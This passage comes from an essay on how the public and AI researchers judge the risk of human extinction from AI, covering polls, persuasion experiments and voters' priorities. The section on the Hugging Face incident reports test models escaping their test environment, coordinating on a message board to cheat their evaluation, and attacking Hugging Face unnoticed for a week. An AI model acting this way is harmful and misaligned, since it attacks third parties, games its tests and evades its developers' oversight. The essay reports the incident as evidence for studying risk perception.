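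Coxon said that the people building AI are afraid, and Hubinger and Marks confirmed this about themselves. Their statements are much better evidence of that fear than of the danger itself, so a listener can be nearly certain that some senior researchers sincerely fear extinction and still doubt that they are right.

Another reason for caution about the 56% is that a listener who reached it could be far more alarmed than Hubinger, who gave "more than 10%". This can make sense if each expert has evidence that the others lack, because the listener can combine it all. But colleagues who have discussed the danger for years have probably shared most of their evidence already, and their own estimates reflect it.

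Journalists also affect which researchers people hear from. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, each of whom would independently warn the public with a probability of 5% if the danger were real and 1% if it weren't. A researcher picked at random is then five times as likely to give a warning if the danger is real. But journalists report on whoever speaks out, and even if there were no danger, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 would speak out is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%. So learning only that somebody at the company has given a warning should hardly change how likely the listener thinks the danger is.

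The number of people who speak out would be far more informative, because we would expect about 50 warnings if the danger were real and about 10 if it weren't. A listener therefore needs to know the views of the researchers who stay silent as well as those of the researchers in the headlines.

### Distrust and the marketing argument

Americans have little trust in the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% said they had no trust at all in them, 29% said "not so much," and only 3% said they had a lot. The CBS News poll that month found that people tend not to expect AI companies to manage the technology responsibly on their own.

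Many people distrust AI companies and are still afraid. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% of respondents were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in AI leaders, so at least 47% were in both groups. These people are very unlikely to have become afraid because they trusted chief executives. Many may be afraid because they think the wrong people are in charge, in which case a company's reassurance would do little to calm them.

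But distrust can also lead people to dismiss the warnings. Critics argue that AI companies profit from talk of doom, and the Hindustan Times explainer describes several ways they could do so. Warning that a product might destroy the world can advertise how powerful it is. Talk of extinction may also distract regulators from other problems, such as the construction of data centres. And strict safety rules could hold back smaller competitors, which David Sacks, an AI investor and informal adviser to President Trump, has called a "regulatory capture agenda". Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suspected that some of the September messaging could be "PR and marketing" because Anthropic and OpenAI were approaching stock market listings.

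If a company would give the same warning whether or not the danger was real, its warning is not evidence of the danger or against it. The listener multiplies the odds by one and stays at 1%.

Anthropic and OpenAI say their warnings are sincere. Their word alone doesn't prove this, but if the warnings were only marketing, they should come mainly from people with products to sell. People with much less to gain give the same warning. Coxon gave up his job and accused his former employers of gambling with people's lives, which is unlikely to have been an attempt to advertise them. Academics such as Yoshua Bengio signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and MIRI, which also warns of extinction, has no AI to sell.

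Listeners have reason to take more notice of people who speak against their own interests, and experiments suggest that they do. In a 1966 study, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had students read the views of a convicted criminal, who was persuasive when he argued for stronger courts but not when he argued for weaker ones. By this standard, an employee who resigns to warn about AI should be more believable than a chief executive who gives the same warning.

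Geudens tries to weaken Coxon's credibility. He points out that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only about four months and worked on pretraining, not safety. Coxon also spoke to the *Wall Street Journal* before posting, and asked a group chat of about ten people, including the founder of an AI safety non-profit, to spread his post. His short time at Anthropic and his role there matter for judging his expertise, but they matter less for judging his report of what colleagues say in private, especially since Hubinger, who does work on safety, publicly agreed with him. The publicity shows that he planned the post, but someone who sincerely believed that everyone might die would also want as many readers as possible.

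The reply to the marketing argument also has limits. A non-profit that warns about AI depends on donors who share its fears, and academics can build reputations on alarming forecasts. Sceptics have interests too. Sacks, for example, invests in AI and may gain from weaker rules. Academics also disagree with one another. According to SmarterArticles, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute called *Terminator* scenarios a distraction from real problems. Showing that people are sincere defeats the claim that their warnings are a sales pitch, but it doesn't show that the warnings are correct.

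Sincerity and self-interest can also go together. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A sincere executive would look for a plan that his company could survive, though a critic may see this as proof of a commercial motive. The public seems split. SmarterArticles reports that in the Politico poll about half of Americans said the AI leaders who give these warnings genuinely believe them.

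### What AI researchers as a body report

The best way to check the views of a few prominent people is to ask the whole field. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers in the University College London survey that Karanam also drew on. The team wrote to 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online. One of their questions was "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

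| Main worry, in researchers' own words | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse, such as incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

More researchers were worried about hype than about existential risk. Even the combined share for existential risk, disempowerment, and alignment and control was at most 8.4%, since one answer could count under several headings. Researchers were also much more positive about AI than the public. Only 9% thought that its risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 survey.

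On specific harms, however, researchers and the British public largely agreed. Both groups' top three choices from a list were disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime. It is therefore hard to blame the public's worries, at least about everyday harms, on ignorance of the technology.

O'Donovan and colleagues see the 3% as a corrective to the attention existential risk receives. It shows that Coxon and Hubinger are unusual in what they worry about most. But it doesn't show that the other researchers consider extinction impossible or even very unlikely, because the survey asked them to name one worry, not estimate a probability. Someone who thought extinction had a 5% chance of happening could still name misinformation, which is already happening.

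The median answer in the AI Impacts survey, which did ask for probabilities, was a 5% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. So, much like the public, many researchers accept a serious risk when asked about it, but few bring it up themselves. Hubinger's estimate is still well above the typical researcher's. He gave a more than 10% chance that everyone dies within ten years, while the median researcher gave a 5% chance of a broader outcome within a hundred years.

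Staff at the leading companies may be better placed to judge the danger because they see models before anyone else does. If Marks is right that senior employees are the most concerned, knowing more may make people more afraid. But people who fear extinction are also more likely to join these companies. Both companies started with a mission to avoid catastrophe and, as the Hindustan Times explainer notes, attracted many employees who share it. The employees most committed to that mission may also be the most likely to stay and reach senior positions.

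In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% of the researchers worked at universities or research organisations. They had less to gain from AI companies' success, but many had probably never worked on the most advanced systems. Respondents at companies of all kinds were more likely than the others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, which we would not expect if the industry as a whole were spreading alarm.

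Only 7.6% of the people invited to take the survey did so, and they answered in June and July 2024. By Amodei's account, the acceleration that prompted his essay began around the summer of 2026, so the survey can't show how many researchers have since come to share Hubinger's fear of self-improving AI.

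## What happens to concern when the danger is explained

In the warnings of September 2026, people mostly heard that experts were afraid, not how AI would kill anyone. Several research groups have given people more information, such as an argument, a news article or an account of a real incident, and measured whether their concern rose. A rise doesn't prove that the explanation caused it, because reading about how AI could cause extinction also reminds people of the danger. Separating the two effects requires a comparison with people who hear about the danger but not its cause.

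### An hour of argument at Harvard

Greg Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a public event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, arguing that sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments he had gathered beforehand. One was that language models learn from human writing, so they may be better than earlier kinds of AI at interpreting human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

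About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same anonymous questions before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoints.

The median moved by 20 points, which makes the change look bigger than it was. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. The median could only jump from one range to the next, so a few people crossing the 60% line were enough to move it that far.

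People who had heard least about the subject moved most.

| Had heard about the argument before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Nine of the 15 relative newcomers changed their answers, and all nine raised them. If each had been equally likely to go up or down, all nine would have gone up only once in 512 tries. The experts' result is much weaker evidence because only two of them changed their answers. Both lowered them, which would happen by chance one time in four.

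Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the event, which could have exaggerated this pattern. People who changed their minds because of the talk might have decided in hindsight that they had known only "a little" beforehand, which would raise the proportion of people in that group who changed their minds.

The audience was also far from typical. Before Soares spoke, its median estimate was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question. 93% of the audience already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. People who choose to hear about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may be unusually open to its argument.

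Audience members may also have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just listened to for an hour. Anonymous polling reduces that pressure but can't remove it. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and if some of them left because they were unconvinced, the results overstate the effect. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study, so an independent team should repeat the study. Like the FrameWorks test of definitions of AI, the study also had no comparison group.

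Confidence rose along with the estimates, from an average of 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Among those who had heard only a little before, it rose by 0.80. Respondents may have felt surer because they now understood the argument, but people also feel sure they understand locks and zips until they are asked to explain how they work. The survey measured probability, confidence and priority, not understanding, so it doesn't show how many respondents could have repeated the argument.

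### One argument at a time

In 2024, AI Impacts tested much shorter explanations on the American public for *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. It showed each person one written argument and asked, before and after, how likely very advanced AI was to cause extinction or substantial disempowerment. About 570 people took part over four rounds. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer again. The average rose by about 1.3 points, a fifth of the rise at Harvard.

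One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. It was introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but the text said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. The decoy ranked third worst at raising people's estimates but third best for how compelling people found it. AI Impacts took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell a good argument from noise. Only about 45 people saw each argument, so the ranking is uncertain, and AI Impacts itself calls the poll small and scrappy. Still, this is one of the few studies in which some people were told that AI was dangerous without being given a reason, and giving a reason made little difference.

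Counterarguments made a much larger difference. In the first round, each argument came with a list of objections, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. Many of the 21 had just called the argument fairly compelling. In later rounds AI Impacts cut the objections, and estimates rose overall. The Harvard audience heard objections too, but Soares was there to answer them. A reader of the AI Impacts results suggested testing a similar setup, with a reply printed under each objection.

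The argument from expert opinion did worst, below even the decoy, perhaps because many participants would have found the experts' estimate of the risk reassuring. The text said that experts put the chance of extinction at, for example, 5%, while participants' own estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%.

The arguments that raised estimates most were about people losing control of human affairs, for instance through catastrophic tools or events that move too fast. Arguments about machines as a new and more capable species raised them less. This fits the surveys in which people blamed other people before they blamed AI.

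Experts are harder to move. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field randomly gave each AI expert one of four short texts:

- an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that summarises the worry about misaligned AI
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a well-known warning that is mostly about other technologies
- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner
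- a *WIRED* article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk

The experts rated nine statements before and after reading, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". They became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to rule out chance. The vivid scenario had much the same effect as the *WIRED* article. They liked Russell's text best. One expert complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

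This seems to contradict the Harvard result. Most of Field's experts knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, so they were newcomers in that sense and should have changed their minds if newcomers are easy to persuade. They may not have because people who build AI already have firm views about what it can do, while a bookshop audience may not. Another possible reason is that they read for less than five minutes instead of listening for an hour. But only 87 of the 111 experts reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each text, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect.

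### Articles and videos

The earliest of these experiments used ordinary journalism. In December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT came out, the Existential Risk Observatory began showing articles and videos about human extinction from AI to 500 American and Dutch adults, in groups of 50. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Both before and after, the Observatory also asked its open question about the three most likely causes of extinction. Afterward, 40% added AI to their list or moved it up, which the Observatory counted as becoming more aware.

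In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven new items, and added a question about concern on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Article or video | Became more aware | Rise in average estimate, in points | Rise in average concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist*, on how to stop AI going rogue | 52% | About 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN, interview with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
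| CNBC, interview with Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| *Time*, article by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| Fox News, video of the White House's response | About 30% | About 8 | 0.7 |
| Fox News, article on an AI pioneer's warning | About 30% | About 4 | 0.9 |

The seventh item, another article in *Time*, raised the average estimate by only about four points.

The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets are more persuasive. More than 80% of participants had at least some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time*, compared with about 58% for Fox News. But the outlets ran different stories, so trust may not explain the difference. A fair test would show people the same article under different outlets' names. With 50 people per item, chance could also readily produce a gap in awareness almost as large as the one between *The Economist* and either Fox News item.

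These results probably overstate how much people learned. The Observatory's open question works more like a prompted one when people have just read an article about AI extinction. Someone who adds AI to their list minutes later remembers the article's topic but may not have followed its reasoning.

The Fox News video raised the average estimate about as much as the article in *The Economist* did, even though its title referred to the White House's response to concerns about AI and not to how AI might kill anyone. This suggests that concern may rise without an explanation of the danger. Longer articles tended to raise awareness more than shorter ones, as we would expect if explanation helps, but they also mention the danger more often. The Observatory also found exceptions, such as a *Washington Post* article that raised awareness much less than a *Salon* article of about the same length.

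### The Hugging Face incident

A real event gives people a concrete example of the danger, which an argument about the future can't. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that in July 2026 several models OpenAI was testing hacked their way out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the attack on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called it "possibly the first of its kind", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

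Many of the details became public on 26 August, when OpenAI published its findings, as did two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 AI agents had used an improvised message board to discuss how to pass OpenAI's test, including by cheating. More than 700 of them took part in the attack, and OpenAI took a week to notice.

The research firm Engagious happened to be testing messages about AI risk at the time. It held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July and again on 13 and 20 August. In these "dial tests", people listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about each passage.

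Both scripts argued for safety rules and began with present problems such as lost jobs, data centres and harm to children. The first-round script then cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with a plain account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that talk of catastrophic risks no longer struck people as scaremongering.

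This suggests that an example can persuade people when testimony doesn't, at least if they distrust the witnesses. But the new script also differed in other ways. Engagious replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is dehumanising, which was much better received. The script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and conceding this obvious objection may have made the audience more receptive. More news about AI had also come out between the two rounds.

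Engagious didn't publish scores or the number of participants, so nobody outside the firm can judge how large the "sizable" effect was. Its memo names no client but reads as advice on how to argue for regulation, so the firm's customers have a reason to hope the script is persuasive. But the groups also heard an optimistic script about AI and disbelieved many of its promises about health, food and the economy, so they weren't simply agreeing with whatever they heard.

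The incident can help explain why an AI system would do something its makers didn't want, which is the step people most often leave out. The agents were trying to pass a test, which didn't require hating anyone. A listener who understands this has learned something about misalignment, but still has no reason to think that everyone would die. Engagious asked participants for reactions, not explanations, so it's unclear whether they took away the motive or only the image of machines on the loose.

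The groups' support for regulation didn't depend on the incident. In the first round, people already favoured all six policies in the script, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. Making extinction plausible may therefore matter less to campaigners than it seems, especially since *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, another message test, found that extinction was the weakest theme for mobilising people.

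National surveys after the incident are consistent with the focus groups, but they can't isolate the incident's effect. The share of Americans who named AI in the Existential Risk Observatory's open question rose ten points during 2026. The rise is probably real, since its margin of error is about seven points. The Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* suggests that faster progress in AI and a "rogue AI summer" of heavy media coverage may have caused it, but offers this only as a feeling. In the September poll that The Straits Times reported, 55% said slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad, but by then people had also heard that month's warnings from inside the AI companies.

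### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think that explaining the danger does damage even when it works, because attention is limited and time spent on extinction is taken from problems such as biased software and misinformation. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* responds to that editorial and to other critics who think existential risk gets too much attention.

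*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes this argument premise by premise. Critics claim, for example, that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI. For that to support their conclusion, the talk has to be a cause of the investment, and the investment has to draw attention away from present harms. Either claim could be false, since ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry, and investors' enthusiasm doesn't obviously stop anyone from studying bias.

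Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk makes people worry less about AI's immediate harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with their opening lines, about either existential risk, immediate harms or AI's benefits, except for a control group that read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups read about different subjects in the same style.

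Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed these ratings. The last column gives p-values corrected for testing many hypotheses. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

| Rating | Experiment and scale | Change | Corrected p-value |
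|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harms | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
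| Impact of immediate harms | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings for those harms should have fallen. Six of the seven rose, though only one of those rises is clearly more than chance. The other fell by 0.42 points in May, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger June experiment didn't reproduce that fall, and a simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. A small distraction effect is still possible, but a large one looks unlikely.

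In the June experiment, the headlines made existential harms more prominent, but people still rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, and thought those harms more likely, whichever headlines they had read.

The experiments have limits that matter for the wider dispute. Participants read a handful of headlines once, whereas critics worry about years of news coverage. Participants also rated each danger separately, so they could say they were very worried about all of them. YouGov's results changed a lot when people had to choose among causes of extinction. Hoes and Gilardi did have people rank harms in the first two experiments, but their test of distraction relies on the separate ratings.

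Governments and research funders have to choose between risks because their staff and money are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the experiments as evidence that talk of extinction doesn't distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open whether it affects funding, expertise and what regulators pay attention to. Critics whose claim was always about institutions can therefore accept the results. To support that claim, they would need to show that talk of extinction moved money or staff away from present harms.

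### Explanation, example or repetition

Merely mentioning the danger has some effect. Five headlines, though too short to give a proper causal account, raised people's rating of AI's capacity for existential harm by about a quarter of a point out of five. Prompted polls suggest the same thing.

It is much less clear that explaining how extinction would happen adds anything. The Harvard audience heard the fullest explanation and newcomers moved furthest, but they also spent an hour thinking about the subject among people who took it seriously. AI Impacts compared reasons with a decoy and found only a small difference. Its texts were short and its sample was small, so a good explanation may still work better than a bad one, but the evidence doesn't show that yet.

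An example may have more force than an argument because it makes a remote danger feel close. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a way to make two risks unrelated to AI extinction feel close. An AI system helped participants write a story about how the risk would affect their own lives. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the stories were about cuts to science funding that had delayed an appointment with a specialist by 14 months. In the other, with 894 people, they were about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life. Some participants instead read an expert's story on the same issue, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

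Compared with the expert's story, writing a personal one raised closeness by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. A change of that size would move an average person past about 14% of the others. Support for action rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but 0.16 for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this may be partly because satellite security is less politically divisive, though they also measured support differently in the two experiments. As at Harvard, people who knew less about the subject generally changed more.

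The method would be awkward to apply to extinction. Participants could picture a missed appointment because they would live through it. A story about losing control of AI could start with a frozen bank account or a hospital whose systems had failed, and might well feel close. But as the details became more familiar, the story would become more about a disaster that people survive.

Repetition is the least studied of these influences, although it may be the most important outside the laboratory. In 1977 Lynn Hasher and colleagues had students rate the truth of plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. The students rated repeated statements as truer over time, whether the statements were true or false. Someone who has seen "AI could kill us all" in fifty headlines may come to believe it in the same way. The experiments on AI extinction measured reactions to a single session,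 usually within minutes, so they can't show what years of coverage do or how long the effect of one good explanation lasts.

None of these studies measured whether people gained causal understanding. AI Impacts came closest by asking "Do you understand this argument?", but people can easily say yes to that and be wrong. Field measured experts' familiarity with safety concepts to describe his sample, not to test whether reading taught them anything. Nobody asked participants to write down, before and after, how AI could lead to everyone's death.

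*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on health chatbots, has a design that could help show how explaining a danger affects concern. It gave some people a warning that named the risks of using a chatbot for health information, and gave others a warning that also explained why chatbots produce those risks. The researchers predicted that the explanation would lower trust further. Because both groups learn what can go wrong, any difference between them comes from learning why.

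The same comparison would work for extinction. One group would read that AI could kill everyone, another would read the steps by which it could happen, and a third would read about the Hugging Face incident, in texts of equal length. A fourth would read about AI without any mention of danger. Everyone would then explain the danger in their own words, immediately and again a month later. Judges who didn't know which text each person had read would count the steps in each explanation. Researchers would need about 400 people per group, or 1,600 in total, to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups. Hoes and Gilardi recruited three times as many for their last experiment.

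Explaining the danger could make people more or less afraid. Someone who knows how AI might cause extinction can doubt a particular step instead of having to accept or reject the whole claim. For example, a person who learns that a rogue AI would need laboratories might conclude that governments could guard them. But someone who felt safe mainly because they doubted AI could be conscious might become more afraid after learning that misaligned goals don't require consciousness.

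## Why fear of extinction rarely becomes a political priority

In a poll Jain reported for The Argument in June 2026, 27% of registered voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2% who did both.

Voters who didn't expect extinction were nearly as likely to put AI in their top two issues. This group made up 73% of all voters. Those in it who ranked AI that high made up 4% of all voters, or about 5% of the group, compared with 7% of voters who expected extinction. Because these figures are rounded, the gap may not be real. Expecting AI to kill everyone seems to have little bearing on its salience, meaning how high the issue ranks among the things a person cares about or votes on.

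The article's title says that these voters "don't care", which is unfair because someone who put AI third, after the cost of living and health care, would count among the 25%.

### AI in the midterm elections

The Argument ran its poll before the Hugging Face attack and the September warnings. AI mattered to more voters by the November midterms, though mostly for reasons unrelated to extinction.

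In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (October 2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote. It ranked 11th of 16 issues, just ahead of environment and climate policy (41%) and far behind the economy (84%). AI was very important to 54% of Democratic voters and 34% of Republican voters. The difference between Pew's 44% and The Argument's 6% doesn't show a trend, because Pew let voters call all 16 issues very important, while The Argument let them choose only two.

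Other polls also rank AI in the middle of voters' priorities or lower. An AP-NORC survey reported in National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* found that about four in ten voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for Congress, while eight in ten wanted the same for living costs. When Pew asked voters to say in their own words what candidates should discuss, 29% named an economic concern, according to NDTV's *US Midterms*. The second most common answer was government ethics, at 9%, so at most 9% can have named AI. The main evidence against this pattern is a September Emerson poll, also cited by NDTV, which found that AI regulation was among the most important factors tested, alongside the Iran war, jobs and petrol prices.

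Data centres mattered more to voters than AI in general. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes the same question as also covering AI, so it's unclear how much of the 56% is about data centres specifically. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial one.

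Most people who oppose data centres don't mention human extinction. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey in which 1,000 Americans were asked to explain their opposition in their own words. Environmental damage came up most often (28%), followed by quality of life (15%), distrust of AI and its industry (13%) and utility bills (10%). Some people in the third group may fear extinction, but the respondent quoted from that group wanted AI to be "better regulated" and "proven safe" before massive deployment, without saying what might go wrong.

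This fits what Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued in June. They said that the danger stays theoretical until voters see AI's effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. Their poll found that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where people already have the most experience of AI. Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI a salient issue. The example of data centres suggests that noise and higher electricity bills can be enough, at least for policy on data centres and electricity costs.

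### How likely extinction would have to be

Perhaps people don't think extinction is likely enough to make it a top priority. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, with four studies in the United States and one in China. They asked about extinction from any cause, so their results apply to AI only indirectly.

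Coleman and colleagues ran five studies. In two surveys, one of 185 Americans and one of 143 Chinese people, they asked how likely extinction was within about a century, and how likely it would have to be for governments and society to make preventing it their highest priority. In a third survey, 251 Americans ranked eight social issues. In the other two studies, with 1,000 and 568 Americans, the researchers tried to change people's priorities. The table gives priority scores from −3 to +3, where a positive score means that people favoured preventing extinction over current issues such as education and homelessness.

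| Group | Median estimate of extinction | Median chance needed for top priority | Needed a higher chance than they estimated | Priority score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US survey, 2022 | 5% | 30% | 71% | Not asked |
| Chinese survey, 2023 | 15% | 40% | 64% | Not asked |
| City experiment, comparison group | Not reported | 20% | 75% | +0.54 |
| City experiment, treated group | Not reported | 9.5% | 63% | +0.64 |
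| Training experiment, comparison group | 12% | 22% | 61% | −0.68 |
| Training experiment, treated group | 5% | 20% | 77% | −0.69 |

Most people, then, don't think extinction is likely enough to come first by their own standards, which are very high. Expected value theory, which Coleman and colleagues used as a benchmark, multiplies the chance of an outcome by how much is at stake. With 8.3 billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 415 million expected deaths, and a 30% chance to about 2.5 billion. By this measure, a 1 in 8,300 chance of extinction is at least as bad as a disaster certain to kill a million people, even before counting future generations.

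People say they support work to reduce the risk of extinction. In the 2022 survey, 92% thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, and the median respondent wanted to spend 11% of the world's income on it, compared with the 2% they thought it already received. Some 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But 71% of the same sample put the chance of extinction below the level they thought would justify making it the highest priority. At least 34% must therefore have given both answers, which contradict each other. People can easily agree that one cause is the top priority when the question mentions no others.

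In the ranking survey, preventing extinction came sixth of eight issues, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

In the city experiment, the treated group first said how likely a disaster would have to be to become the top priority if it would kill everyone in a city of a million. This was meant to highlight how much larger extinction is. It halved how likely people said extinction would have to be to become the top priority, but their actual priorities barely changed. In the training experiment, people spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply probabilities by consequences, and 85% of them solved at least two of three practice problems, but their priorities didn't change either. The training did lower their estimates of the probability of extinction, perhaps because practice with probabilities made them warier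 of giving high numbers.

Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed and not depend much on their beliefs about probability. The city experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The share of people who needed a higher chance of extinction than they estimated before they would prioritize it fell by only 12 percentage points, so only about one person in eight had a new reason to change priorities. If each of them had moved two points towards prioritizing extinction, the group's average would have risen by about 0.25. The observed rise was 0.10, with a margin of error of about 0.18, so the experiment can't rule out an effect of that size.

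In the priority scores, people in the first experiment slightly favoured preventing extinction, while people in the second, two months later, favoured current issues. Everyone in the first experiment had just read about a risk that would kill the world's whole population. If that explains the difference, priorities are less fixed than they seem, and a vivid description may change them more than arithmetic does.

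People may also give extinction a lower priority because they see it mainly as a very large number of deaths. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) used a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Among participants who ranked these from best to worst in that order, only 23% of Britons and 19% of Americans thought going from 80% to 100% was worse than going from no deaths to 80%, although only the step to 100% ends humanity's future. The British figure rose to 50% when the text reminded people of the long-term consequences, and to 77% when it described a wonderful future for the survivors' descendants.

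Both views are defensible. A person who cares most about those alive today can reasonably put health care ahead of a 5% risk of extinction later in the century, particularly if they doubt that anyone knows how to reduce it. But that person has little reason to treat extinction differently from any other enormous disaster, so it has to compete with disasters that are already happening.

### What makes people want to act

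Campaigners have concluded from AI's low salience that they should talk about something other than extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. The aim was to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

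They used a method called maximum difference scaling, which works like this:

1. A respondent sees four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picks the most and the least compelling.
2. The respondent does this 15 times with different sets, so each message comes up about three times per person.
3. The researchers compare how often people picked each message as best and as worst. A message that people choose equally often for both scores about zero.

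Messages about jobs scored highest. Those about children also scored well, and their scores varied least. Existential risk scored lowest overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the results are slightly more mixed than the claim in the paper's abstract that it scored lowest "across all demographics".

Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the low score is unlikely to be chance, but it's harder to tell what caused it. Each theme had only three messages, so one clumsy sentence can lower the score of a whole theme. An unpopular message about an AI therapist did this to mental health. Respondents also had to choose something as least compelling, so the theme in last place may still persuade people, just less than the others. They didn't have to sign or send anything, so the test didn't measure whether the messages would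 lead them to act. The test also took place a year before the warnings of September 2026, which may have made extinction seem less remote.

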